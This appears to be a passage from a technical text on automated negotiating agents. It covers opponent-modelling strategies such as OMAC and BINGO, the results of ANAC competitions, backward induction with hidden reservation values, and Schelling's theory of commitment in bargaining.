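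IAMhaggler2011 has no estimate of u2, so it cannot search for the offer at its target level that the opponent would like best. Instead, it proposes random offers within 0.025 of its target and relies on making many of them. When its target falls below the best offer it has received, it proposes that offer back to the opponent. Williams and colleagues suggested that a model of the opponent's preferences could improve this part of the agent.

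They tested it against the top six agents from the 2010 competition. The negotiations used that competition's three scenarios, each with and without discounting, and they repeated the whole tournament 20 times. They did this with r = 1 and again with r = 4, and Agent K had the second-highest normalised score both times.

| Version | Raw score | Agent K's raw score | Normalised score | Agent K's normalised score | Score against itself |
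|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.846 | 0.688 | 0.722 |
| r = 4 | 0.459 | 0.395 | 0.887 | 0.665 | 0.605 |

The normalised score measures an agent's result against the best and worst results in the tournament. The risk-seeking version (r = 4) got less utility than the risk-neutral one (r = 1) but a higher normalised score, because its slow concessions reduced most opponents' utility even more than its own. The risk-seeking version is therefore better for winning a tournament, but a company that wants good contracts should prefer the risk-neutral one. The risk-neutral version also did better against a copy of itself, reaching 92% of the maximum possible average, compared with 77% for the risk-seeking version.

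The agent's lead came from the largest scenario, where no other agent scored more than 62% of its score. In the two smaller scenarios, some agents beat it by up to 16%. The comparison also favoured it somewhat, because its opponents were designed for a competition without discounting, and half of the test used discounting. Agent K, for example, had no rule for settling early when delay reduced the value of a deal.

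In the 2011 competition, IAMhaggler2011 finished behind HardHeaded, a much less flexible agent that won. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) found in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* that the most adaptive strategies in that competition were robust across opponents but did not necessarily win.

### OMAC: a forecast with a falling floor

OMAC, short for "Opponent Modeling and Adaptive Concession", guards against forecasts that are too low by comparing them with a schedule of its own. Chen and Weiss, in *An Efficient and Adaptive Approach to Negotiation in Complex Environments*, call this schedule the reserved utility function:

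R(t) = ures + (1 − t^(1/γ)) · (umax · δ^η − ures)

Here ures is the lowest utility the agent will accept, umax is the utility of its favourite deal, and γ sets the shape of the curve, as before. The factor δ^η lowers the starting point when delay reduces a deal's utility. Chen and Weiss set η to 0.2, so with umax = 1 the schedule starts at 1 without discounting and at 0.83 with δ = 0.4.

OMAC forecasts the opponent's offers over the next 15% of the negotiation, and adds a small allowance for their variation around the trend. It then discounts both the forecast and R(t), and does one of three things:

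- If the forecast rises above R(t) at some point, OMAC picks the time when it exceeds R(t) by the most. It takes the forecast utility at that time as its goal and moves towards it in a straight line.
- If the forecast stays below R(t) but comes within about 5% of it, OMAC takes the forecast at the closest point as its goal. Chen and Weiss wanted to avoid losing a good deal by holding out for a slightly better one.
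- If the forecast is lower than that, OMAC ignores it and follows R(t).

Suppose R(t) is 0.70 throughout the forecast period and there is no discounting. If the forecast peaks at 0.78 or 0.68, OMAC takes that peak as its target. If it peaks at 0.40, OMAC keeps demanding 0.70. In that last case, IAMhaggler2011 might set a target below 0.40 if it expected no improvement before the deadline.

OMAC doesn't multiply its goal by a chance of acceptance, so it can't directly lower its demand when the forecast is uncertain. A more erratic opponent even increases the allowance it adds. OMAC limits the error by forecasting only a short way ahead and updating the forecast at regular intervals. If the forecast stays too low to use, R(t) still brings the demand down to ures by the deadline.

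It accepts any offer that meets its current demand. Otherwise it proposes a random offer whose value is within 1% of that demand, or repeats its last offer if it finds none. Like IAMhaggler2011, it proposes the opponent's best offer back once its demand falls below that offer's value.

Chen and Weiss tested OMAC against the top five agents of 2011 in five scenarios, each with and without discounting. Each negotiation lasted up to three minutes, and they ran every tournament ten times. OMAC came first in eight of the ten versions and a close second in the other two.

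| Agent | Normalised score without discounting | With discounting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMAC | 0.831 | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| HardHeaded | 0.741 | 0.623 | 0.682 |
| Gahboninho | 0.807 | 0.555 | 0.681 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.474 | 0.602 | 0.538 |

IAMhaggler2011 scored lowest of the six agents when there was no discounting but third-highest when there was. This fits an agent that sometimes settles for too little, since settling early sacrifices less when delay reduces the value of a deal. The test doesn't show how much OMAC gained from its schedule, because the two agents also use different forecasting methods.

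OMAC was newer than the agents it faced, which gave it an advantage, but it also did well against new ones. In the qualifying round of the 2012 Automated Negotiating Agent Competition, which had 17 agents and 52,020 negotiations, it averaged 0.590. CUHKAgent averaged 0.597, and the organisers ranked them joint first because the difference was not statistically significant.

### Planning a whole sequence of offers

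All of these agents choose a target and then concede towards it on a schedule. If agent 1 knows how likely the opponent is to accept each possible deal, it can calculate the best sequence of offers directly. Florijn and colleagues do this with MIA-RVelous (Marginal Improvement Algorithm for Reservation Values).

Let the agent make k offers in order. Offer i is worth ui to it and has acceptance probability ai. The expected utility of the sequence is

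EU = Σi ui · ai · Πj<i (1 − aj) + rv · Πj (1 − aj)

Each term in the sum except the last is the value of an offer multiplied by the chance that the opponent rejects every earlier offer and accepts this one. The last term is the reservation value multiplied by the chance that the opponent rejects every offer. With one offer, the formula becomes rv + (u − rv) · a, the corrected target rule.

The best order for the offers is always from highest utility to lowest. For two neighbouring offers, x and y, putting x first rather than y changes the expected utility by ax · ay · (ux − uy), multiplied by the probability that the negotiation reaches them. The change is positive whenever x is worth more than y. The agent therefore starts high and concedes, and nobody has to choose a concession curve for it.

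The agent still has to decide which offers to include. With n possible deals and D rounds there are n^D sequences, too many to check, so MIA-RVelous builds the sequence one offer at a time. At each step, it tries adding each unused offer in its proper place and keeps the one that raises the expected utility most. Florijn and colleagues prove that this gives the best sequence. The work grows with n² · D, so 1,000 deals and 100 rounds take on the order of 100 million steps, instead of a search through 10^300 sequences.

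In the restaurant example, Bo had time for only one proposal, and having a meal in the freezer made sushi the best choice instead of fast food. If Bo has time for two proposals, the backup changes the second one:

| Bo's proposals, in order | Expected utility, no backup | Expected utility, backup worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi, then Italian | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Sushi, then fast food | 0.40 | 0.41 |
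| Italian, then fast food | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Without a backup, Bo should ask for sushi and then make the safe proposal. With the meal in the freezer, Bo can risk proposing Italian instead of the safe option, even though Ace will probably refuse. With three proposals, Bo should go through all the restaurants in order of preference, with or without the backup. A reservation value therefore matters most when a negotiator doesn't have time to make every worthwhile proposal.

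The proof depends on a static acceptance model, in which an offer's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on when the agent makes it or on what the opponent has already refused. A time-based opponent violates this assumption. In the seven-offer example, the opponent will never accept C before round 90 and will always accept it afterwards. No single probability describes both periods, and if a plan proposes C only once, in round 40, the opponent will refuse it.

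A refusal also gives agent 1 information about z. Suppose z again has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and agent 1 has a reservation value of 0.30. It has two offers left before the deadline, too close together for the opponent to concede in between. Agent 1 first asks for 0.70, and the opponent refuses. Before the refusal, a demand of 0.61 had an 82% chance of success, but now that agent 1 knows z is below 0.70, the chance is 63%. A static model would still use 82% and so overestimate the value of the two-offer sequence as 0.63 instead of 0.60.

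Agent 1 can reduce both errors by updating the acceptance probabilities after every refusal and replanning the remaining offers. But Florijn and colleagues' proof then shows only that each new plan is optimal if its probabilities stay fixed. It doesn't show that the series of plans is optimal, because early plans don't account for what agent 1 will learn from the replies.

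## Backward induction when only the reservation value is hidden

Backward induction takes the opponent's future replies into account. Agent 1 works out what a rational opponent would do in the last round, uses that to choose its own move in the round before, and continues back to the current round.

Backward induction is simple when each side knows everything about the other. *Bilateral bargaining with one-sided uncertain reserve prices* (An, Gatti and Lesser, 2012) gives an example in which a good is worth 100 to a buyer and nothing to the seller. In round 10, the last round, the seller will accept any price, so the buyer offers 0 in round 9. The buyer loses a quarter of its gain by waiting a round, so in round 8 the seller can ask for 25 and the buyer will accept. The seller loses a fifth by waiting, so the buyer offers 20 in round 7, and so on back to the start.

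A buyer that doesn't know the seller's reservation price can't predict what the seller will accept in round 10, so the calculation can't start. The 2024 Automated Negotiation League, part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), isolated this problem.

### The 2024 league

The league gave each agent both utility functions, u1 and u2, but kept the reservation values private. An agent therefore needed to learn only the point at which its opponent would rather have no deal, not its opponent's preferences. According to Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), the competition's organisers, 21 teams entered. Deadlines ranged from 10 to 10,000 rounds, and a negotiation had about 1,000 possible offers.

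The rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023) describe three types of scenario. In the first, the agents split a pie, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the second, one side's utility falls along a curve as the other's rises, and in the third it falls along a series of straight segments. Some scenarios also contained offers that were not Pareto-optimal. Agents met the same opponents several times but could not store anything between negotiations, so they had to estimate the opponent's reservation value from scratch in each negotiation.

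There was no penalty for delay, and most entrants waited until the last moment to act. They estimated the reservation value with the methods described earlier, including curve fitting and Bayesian learning, and one team used a neural network. The table gives the results for the five finalists whose methods are known. The Nash score is higher for deals closer to the one that maximises (u1 − rv1) · (u2 − rv2), the product of the two sides' gains.

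| Agent | Method | Individual score (rank of 10) | Nash score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shochan | Adapts to the opponent and the type of scenario | 0.4051 (1) | 0.8847 (1) |
| UOAgent | Time-based | 0.4038 (2) | 0.8668 (5) |
| AgentRenting2024 | Neural network | 0.3939 (3) | 0.8654 (6) |
| NayesianNice | Bayesian learning | 0.3328 (7) | 0.8782 (3) |
| CARCAgent | Curve fitting and linear regression | 0.3130 (8) | 0.8809 (2) |

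Shochan won both categories. It conceded over time instead of holding out to the end when a concession would help the opponent more than it hurt Shochan. UOAgent, which used a time-based strategy, finished only 0.0013 behind.

NayesianNice and CARCAgent did much better on the Nash score than on the individual one. They may have estimated the reservation value well and then asked for too little, but the results can't confirm this because the organisers didn't report how accurate the estimates were.

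### What the individual score measured

The rules and the organisers' paper define the individual score as the agent's average utility, where a failed negotiation counts as its reservation value. De Jonge describes the score as the agent's average gain over its reservation value, so a failed negotiation scores zero.

De Jonge's definition is probably the right one for the published numbers, which ANAC's results page labels "Individual Advantage". The league's software, ANL, is a thin layer over the negotiation library NegMAS, whose *cartesian_tournament* function ranks agents by mean advantage by default. The NegMAS source code calculates advantage as the agreement's utility minus the reservation value.

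The choice of definition shouldn't affect the ranking. If every agent plays the same scenarios from the same sides, switching definitions shifts every score by the same average reservation value. But it does change how to interpret the scores, since Shochan's 0.4051 would be poor as an average utility but is good as an average gain over no deal.

### An upper bound from the opponent's offers

In 2025 de Jonge published BINGO, an algorithm that applies backward induction to the league's problem. BINGO starts by treating every value of rv2 from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A rational opponent's own offers then supply an upper bound on this value:

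b2 = the lowest u2(ω) among the opponent's offers so far

Each time the opponent makes an offer that is worse for itself than all its earlier ones, b2 falls, and BINGO treats every value from 0 to the new b2 as equally likely.

In the seven-offer example, suppose the opponent has proposed F, E and D. D is worth 0.75 to it, so b2 is 0.75. The real reservation value is 0.30, so the bound is loose, but it is correct however fast the opponent concedes. A fitted curve might give a closer estimate, but it might also be badly wrong.

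The opponent can do the same with agent 1's offers. If agent 1 has proposed A and B, the opponent knows that rv1 is at most 0.90, which is the bound b1.

### The last two rounds

If each agent's move counts as one round and the opponent moves last, then in the last round the opponent can only accept agent 1's final offer or let the negotiation fail. A rational opponent accepts if the offer is worth at least rv2 to it.

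In the second-to-last round, agent 1 therefore needs to know how likely it is that rv2 is no higher than u2(ω). Under the uniform belief, that probability is u2(ω)/b2 for an offer worth at most b2 to the opponent, and 1 for a better offer. If the opponent refuses, agent 1 gets rv1. Proposing an offer ω with u2(ω) ≤ b2 is therefore worth

rv1 + u2(ω) · (u1(ω) − rv1)/b2

This is the earlier target rule, rv1 + (β − rv1) · Pa, except that the acceptance probability Pa comes from the bound instead of a forecast.

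Suppose the two agents are splitting a pie of size 1 and rv1 is 0.2. The opponent has just proposed an even split, so b2 is 0.5.

| Agent 1 asks for | Left for the opponent | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility for agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.515 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.440 |

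Agent 1 can accept the even split and be certain of 0.50. It does slightly better on average by refusing and asking for 0.60, although one time in five it ends up with 0.20.

The best demand here doesn't depend on b2. Dividing by b2 scales the possible gains from all these demands equally, so agent 1 only has to maximise u2(ω) · (u1(ω) − rv1). For the pie this is (1 − x)(x − rv1), where x is agent 1's share, and the maximum is at

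x = (1 + rv1)/2

Agent 1 should ask for the point halfway between its own reservation value and the whole pie, unless the opponent has just offered it at least that much, in which case it should accept. This request maximizes the product used in the league's Nash score with rv2 set to zero, so agent 1 proposes the Nash deal for an opponent that has no alternative to agreement.

The same formula works for several issues. In the seven-offer example, agent 1 has a reservation value of 0.30 and the opponent has just proposed D, so b2 is 0.75.

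| Agent 1's last move | u1 | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose A | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Propose B | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Propose C | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Propose G | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Accept D | 0.65 | – | 0.65 |

Agent 1 should refuse D and propose C. The opponent will accept, because C meets its target.

### One round earlier

In the third-to-last round, the opponent makes a proposal, knowing that agent 1 will have the last offer. In the pie example, suppose for now that the opponent knows rv1 is 0.2. Agent 1 will then accept a share of 0.60 or more. If offered less, it will refuse and ask for 0.60.

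The opponent can therefore get 0.40 in the last round whatever it proposes now. Asking for less would give away part of the pie, and the opponent loses nothing by asking for more. Since it doesn't know rv1, it should ask for at least half. It can't lose by doing so, because Agent 1's final demand is never below half.

An opponent with a good alternative can easily lose a deal here. Suppose rv2 is 0.6 and the opponent proposes 0.3 for agent 1 and 0.7 for itself, which would benefit both. After this offer b2 becomes 0.7. Agent 1 would get 0.30 by accepting, but it expects 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4/0.7 = 0.43 from asking for 0.60, so it refuses. The opponent can't accept the remaining 0.40, and both end up worse off than under the proposed split. The opponent can't prove that it needs 0.6, because one that needed only 0.1 would also gain from asking for 0.7.

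### What agent 1's own offers reveal

In the fourth-to-last round, agent 1 makes a proposal that the opponent can accept or refuse. If the opponent refuses, it expects agent 1's last offer to leave it (1 − rv1)/2, so it has to estimate rv1, and agent 1's proposal affects that estimate. If agent 1 asks for x, and has never asked for less, the opponent believes rv1 is uniformly distributed from 0 to x, and so expects the last offer to be worth 1/2 − x/4 to it on average.

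For an opponent with a reservation value of 0, the choice looks like this:

| Agent 1 asks for | Opponent gets by accepting | Opponent expects by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | Accept |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.350 | Accept |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.338 | Accept |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.325 | Refuse |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.300 | Refuse |

The opponent accepts any demand up to two-thirds. A higher demand lowers what the opponent expects to get by waiting, because agent 1 may have a high reservation value and demand even more at the end.

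With rv1 = 0.2, agent 1 can get 0.65 from this opponent now, more than the 0.60 it would ask for in its last offer. It can do this only because the opponent doesn't know rv1. An opponent that knew rv1 was 0.2 would expect to get 0.40 at the end, so it would refuse 0.35 now.

An early concession can therefore lower agent 1's eventual share even if the opponent refuses it. If agent 1 had once proposed to take 0.30, the bound b1 would stay at 0.30 for the rest of the negotiation, whatever agent 1 asked for later. The opponent would then expect 0.425 from waiting and refuse any demand above 0.575.

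Here each side has to consider how its offer will change the other's belief and therefore the other's next decision. In the best-response argument, agent 1's early offers made no difference because the opponent followed a fixed schedule.

BINGO repeats this reasoning for earlier rounds. For each possible offer, the agent works out the chance of acceptance by comparing what the opponent would get by accepting with what the opponent could expect by refusing. It then multiplies the value of a deal and the value of continuing without one by their probabilities, adds the results, and chooses the offer with the highest total. If the opponent's latest offer is worth at least as much as this best counter-offer, the agent accepts it.

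### How many deals the last demand costs

Backward induction shows that the last proposer has a strong reason to risk rejection by asking for more. Suppose the two sides are splitting a pie of size 1 and make no serious offers until the end. Their reservation values, rv1 for the last proposer and rv2 for the opponent, are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A deal can benefit both sides whenever rv1 + rv2 is below 1, which happens half the time. The last proposer asks for (1 + rv1)/2, and the opponent accepts a quarter of the time, so half of the possible deals fail.

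The share of utility lost is smaller than the share of deals lost, because most of the failed deals would have gained the two sides little. Together, the two sides get an average of 0.125 more than their reservation values, out of a possible 0.167. The last proposer gets two-thirds of the 0.125.

No strategy can entirely remove this kind of loss while the reservation values stay private. *Bargaining with incomplete information*, Cramton's 1984 analysis of bargaining with uniformly distributed private valuations, found that incomplete information makes bargaining inefficient, and more so as preferences become more uncertain. In Cramton's model, the inefficiency takes the form of delay, because bargainers with less to gain take longer to agree. Delay carried no penalty in the league, so the inefficiency appears there as failed negotiations.

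### Refusals carry information too

The lower end of BINGO's belief range stays at 0 even after a refusal, which is a weakness because a refusal should raise agent 1's estimate of rv2.

Suppose agent 1 asks for 0.65 in the fourth-to-last round. An opponent with a reservation value of 0 accepts, as in the table above, but one with a reservation value above about 0.27 refuses. The second opponent loses less from a high final demand because it can fall back on its alternative. After a refusal, agent 1 should rule out reservation values below 0.27. If b2 is 0.8, agent 1's best final demand drops from 0.60 to about 0.47.

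But an opponent that foresees this drop will expect more from waiting. Even with a reservation value of 0, it would refuse 0.35 now to get 0.53 at the end. A refusal then no longer indicates a high reservation value, so agent 1 has no reason to drop its demand to 0.47, and the calculation is circular.

Game theorists handle this with a sequential equilibrium, in which the beliefs follow from the strategies and each strategy is the best choice given the beliefs. An and colleagues argue that beliefs and strategies have to be solved together. They criticise a backward-induction method by Fatima and colleagues that first finds strategies using the initial beliefs and then constructs beliefs to match. An agent may then profit by departing from the strategy this method gives it to change what the other side believes.

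Their own algorithm finds every equilibrium in which neither side acts at random, for price negotiations where only the buyer's reservation price is hidden. The buyer can be one of several types, each with a different reservation price. The algorithm goes through the ways the types might separate at each step, solves the rest of the negotiation for the resulting beliefs, and checks that no type would gain by behaving like another.

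If a buyer with a low reservation price would accept an offer, a buyer with a higher one provably would too. With nine buyer types, the seller therefore has to consider at most nine ways a refusal could change its belief, rather than one for each of the 512 possible subsets of types.

In tests with up to nine types and deadlines of up to 14 rounds, the algorithm took less than 30 seconds on average and found at least one equilibrium in about 99.7% of cases. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so it can't handle a league negotiation with thousands of rounds. There may also be several equilibria, and the algorithm doesn't determine which one the two sides will play. BINGO avoids both problems by using simpler beliefs, but it ignores the information in a refusal.

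### If the opponent isn't rational

BINGO's last-round rule assumes that the opponent accepts anything better than no deal. Many agents don't, including the opponent in the seven-offer example, which refuses B. Aydoğan and colleagues report that most entrants in the 2024 league used bidding and acceptance strategies that didn't concede.

A few such opponents are enough to make the gamble on the pie a bad one. With the 80% chance of acceptance that the formula gives, agent 1 gains 0.02 on average by asking for 0.60 instead of accepting 0.50. Asking for 0.60 is better only if that chance is above 75%. If more than about 6% of opponents refuse every final offer on principle, the chance falls below 75% and agent 1 should accept the even split.

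The uniform belief matters just as much. An opponent that has conceded to an even split may have stopped there because it can't concede much more. If rv2 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, a demand of 0.60 succeeds half the time and has an expected value of 0.40, which is 0.10 less than Agent 1 would get by accepting the even split.

The upper bound fails if the opponent makes a careless offer. For example, if its reservation value is 0.30 but it once proposed a split that left it only 0.25, BINGO would set b2 to 0.25 and treat a demand of 0.75 as certain to succeed. If agent 1 didn't accept the careless offer, it would make that demand at the end and get no deal. A designer could guard against this by giving some probability to values above b2, but then no offer would be certain to succeed.

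### If the two sides don't share the same picture

The earlier steps also require common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each side is rational, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The opponent's decision in the fourth-to-last round depends on what it thinks agent 1 will demand two rounds later, and that demand depends on what agent 1 thinks the opponent will accept. Each earlier round adds another layer to this reasoning, so the assumption is much safer for the last two rounds than for the first fifty.

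Both sides also need to know who makes the last offer. If each has a reservation value of 0.2, the last proposer gets 0.60 and the other side 0.40. In the league, the protocol and the deadline determine who proposes last. With a deadline in clock time, each agent may believe it will make the last offer, and both may refuse a deal that either would have accepted as the final responder.

Backward induction also requires the final offer to be final. Cramton points out that bargainers who can't commit to walking away have to allow for the possibility that talks continue indefinitely, even if both would have been better off with a limit. A software agent in a tournament can't negotiate past the deadline, but a company can usually call its supplier again the next morning. A supplier that expects this has less reason to accept 0.40 tonight.

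Finally, BINGO treats each reservation value as a fixed number. In the 2025 league, described in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (2026), agents negotiated with several opponents in sequence, and the value of one deal could depend on the others. For example, a buyer that needs one machine can refuse the first of four sellers and still buy from one of the other three. Its reservation value with the first seller is what it expects to gain from the other three, and this may fall to zero by the last seller.

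## When the opponent expects the agent to adapt

Suppose an agent and its opponent are splitting a pie of size 1, and each gets nothing without a deal. If the opponent knows that the agent will estimate the opponent's limit and concede exactly that far, it can demand 0.99 and wait. This works more reliably the more accurate the agent's model is, because the agent learns that the opponent will never take less than 0.99, and its best response is to accept the remaining 0.01 rather than get nothing.

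The opponent can do something similar with the seven offers. Agent 1 could hold out for C, worth 0.80 to it, because the opponent's target was 0.50. If the opponent expects agent 1 to adapt, it should raise its target to 0.90. Only E and F then meet the target, so agent 1 settles for E and gets 0.45, while the opponent gets 0.90 instead of 0.55. The opponent shouldn't raise its target to 1.00, because only F would meet it, and agent 1 would walk away since F is worth less to it than no deal.

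The best-response argument holds when the opponent's target is fixed, whatever that target is. But an opponent that understands the argument will choose its target with agent 1's response in mind. It could also make offers that mislead the model, but it doesn't need to, because the model is right in this case.

### A floor under the target

The usual repair is a minimum target, βmin. Agent 1 calculates a target from its model as before but never goes below the floor:

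β1 = max(βmin, the target from the model)

The best floor depends on the opponent. The table compares two opponents in the seven-offer negotiation. One knows agent 1's floor and demands as much as the floor allows. The other has a fixed target of 0.75 and knows nothing about agent 1.

| βmin | Agent 1 gets from the opponent that knows the floor | Agent 1 gets from the opponent with a fixed target |
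|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 (E) | 0.65 (D) |
| 0.60 | 0.65 (D) | 0.65 (D) |
| 0.70 | 0.80 (C) | 0.30 (no deal) |
| 0.85 | 0.90 (B) | 0.30 (no deal) |

A floor of 0.30, agent 1's reservation value, gives no protection beyond the option of walking away. Raising the floor gets agent 1 more from the opponent that concedes to it, but above 0.65 agent 1 loses the deal with the other opponent. The designer of a hardheaded agent faces the same trade-off when choosing a fixed target, so adding a floor to an adaptive agent does not remove the hardest decision.

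The opponent can also have a floor. If both sides of the pie negotiation set their floors at 0.60, they will not agree, however well each models the other.

### Hardheaded or adaptive?

One can treat this choice as a game in which each side picks one of two strategies before negotiating over the pie. A hardheaded agent insists on 0.8 of the pie. An adaptive agent has no minimum share and concedes as far as it must. Two adaptive agents split the pie evenly. In each cell, agent 1's payoff comes first.

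| | Opponent is hardheaded | Opponent is adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is hardheaded** | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Agent 1 is adaptive** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Neither strategy is best against both opponents, because agent 1 should be adaptive against a hardheaded opponent and hardheaded against an adaptive one. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) formally proves the same for negotiation games in which the agents also exchange free-form messages.

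The game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In each, one side is hardheaded and gets 0.8 while the other adapts and gets 0.2. Each side would prefer to be the hardheaded one, and nothing in the game determines which side will be.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random. Let p be the chance that the opponent is hardheaded. Agent 1 then expects 0.8(1 − p) from being hardheaded and 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p) from adapting. The two are equal when

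0.8(1 − p) = 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p), so p = 0.6

Each side is therefore hardheaded with probability 0.6 and earns 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 on average. Both are hardheaded 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, and those negotiations fail. If both adapted, each would earn 0.5.

The 0.6 can also be the share of hardheaded agents in a population, such as the entrants in a tournament. When fewer than 60% are hardheaded, a designer earns more by entering another hardheaded agent. Above 60%, an adaptive agent earns more.

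If the hardheaded agent demands h instead of 0.8, the same calculation gives p = 2h − 1 and average earnings of 2h(1 − h).

| Hardheaded demand | Chance that each side is hardheaded | Negotiations that fail | Average earnings per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 64% | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.02 |

Agents are hardheaded more often when the demand is so extreme that it usually ends in failure. An agent that adapts to a demand of 0.99 gets only 0.01, so it has almost nothing to lose by being hardheaded as well.

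A fallback for both sides has a similar effect. If each side gets 0.1 without a deal and the hardheaded demand is 0.8, p rises to 0.75, more than half of negotiations fail, and average earnings drop from 0.32 to 0.275. In a single negotiation, a better alternative helps the agent that has it, but here it reduces what every agent loses when standing firm leads to no deal, so more of them stand firm.

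### Almost any deal can be an equilibrium

The game has three equilibria even with only two strategies. Real agents can choose among far more, which makes the problem worse. De Jonge proves that, given enough time, every offer that is Pareto-optimal and individually rational is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. An offer is individually rational if it gives each side at least its reservation value.

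The proof constructs the equilibrium from any such offer ω. Each agent proposes only ω, accepts ω or any offer it prefers, and refuses all others. If there is time for one agent to propose ω and the other to answer, they agree on it.

Suppose agent 1 tries another strategy while the opponent keeps to this one. The opponent accepts only offers worth at least u2(ω) to it. Because ω is Pareto-optimal, none of these can be worth more than u1(ω) to agent 1. If there is no deal, agent 1 gets rv1, which is also no more than u1(ω). Agent 1 therefore can't gain by switching, and the same argument applies to the opponent.

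In the seven-offer example, B, C, D and E all meet the conditions, so agent 1 may get anything from 0.45 to 0.90 in equilibrium. Even the dominated offer G can be an equilibrium outcome if each side refuses everything else. The negotiation can also fail in equilibrium. If agent 1 insists on A and the opponent on F, neither gains by giving in, because each prefers no deal to the other's demand.

When both sides play best responses to each other, almost any possible deal can still result. An agent that only calculates best responses therefore needs some other way to determine which equilibrium it is in.

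### Threats that fail at the deadline

One objection to these equilibria is that many depend on what game theorists call non-credible threats, which a rational agent would not carry out. Suppose the opponent insists on E, and agent 1 offers C in the last proposal. The opponent can accept and get 0.55, or refuse and get its reservation value of 0.30. By insisting on E, it implied that it would refuse, but refusing at the deadline would lose it 0.25.

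They exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's plan must remain its best choice at every point in the negotiation, including points that the negotiation would never reach if both followed their plans. If both sides know everything, this requirement leaves only one of the four efficient deals. When agent 1 proposes last, that deal is B, which it can offer because the opponent prefers 0.35 to 0.30. When the opponent proposes last, the remaining deal is E.

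If agent 1 makes the last proposal, it can ignore the opponent's demand for 0.99 and offer a more even split, which a rational opponent with no alternative should accept. But this result favors whichever side proposes last, even if the order is arbitrary, and it requires agent 1 to know the opponent's reservation value. An opponent with a reservation value of 0.99 really would refuse, and its offers look the same as those of an opponent with no alternative that demands 0.99.

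The objection is also weaker for programs than for people, because a program doesn't reconsider at the deadline unless its designer wrote it to. If the code rejects everything below 0.99, the program will reject 0.50 in the last round, even though its owner would have been happy to take it. The designer chose that rule beforehand, when a hardheaded program might have looked like the better choice. An agent can therefore make a credible threat that would be empty coming from a person.

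### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling had built a theory of bargaining around this kind of commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede.

In Schelling's main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would now cost the buyer over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. This makes $16,000 the buyer's real limit, and the seller can only accept or refuse it.

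The commitment works only if the seller knows about it and can't undo it. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. Schelling pointed out that the seller might also pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Schelling observed that a principal can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are difficult to change, provided that the other side can see this. A program with a fixed target meets the first condition but usually not the second, because the opponent usually can't read its code. The opponent sees only a run of tough offers, and many agents make tough offers before conceding at the end. An adaptive opponent may work out that the program won't concede, but another program with a fixed target won't make that inference.

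Schelling argued that when both sides can make commitments, the first to make one wins. But if they bargain by letter, and each letter is binding once signed, both may sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. Designers who write their agents separately and enter them in a tournament are in much the same position. In the mixed equilibrium, 36% of negotiations fail because both sides have committed to incompatible demands.

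Schelling also noticed that being unable to receive messages can be an advantage. A negotiator who can't hear about the other side's commitment can't respond to it, so the other side has to give way. An adaptive agent lacks this advantage because it watches closely for signs that its opponent won't move, and an opponent that knows this has a reason to produce them.

A negotiator can stake its reputation instead of money. A union that bargains with many plants can say that a concession to one would weaken it with all the others, while a company that deals only with that union can't say this. The negotiator has to make its position public, because nobody can hold it to a position they never heard about. A retailer that used the same agent with hundreds of suppliers might build such a reputation, but an agent can't build one in a tournament that keeps no records between negotiations.

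Schelling's evidence was mostly examples, many from diplomacy. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it constantly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay doesn't predict how often commitments succeed or what negotiators lose by making them, but economists have since built models that do. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* follows Schelling in deriving commitment from what a negotiator would lose by backing down. When that loss is very large, the model predicts a single deal, known as the Kalai solution, in which the two sides' gains are in a fixed proportion.

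### Pretending to be obstinate

A negotiator who can't make a binding commitment may still pretend to have made one. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, analysed this bluff when each side thinks there is a small chance that the other is truly obstinate. An obstinate negotiator always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. A rational negotiator can copy this behaviour for as long as it likes.

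When both sides can make offers frequently, a rational negotiator has only two real options, to keep to the obstinate demand or to concede to the other side's. Offering a compromise would reveal that it is rational, and it would soon have to concede because the other side might still be obstinate. The negotiation therefore becomes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

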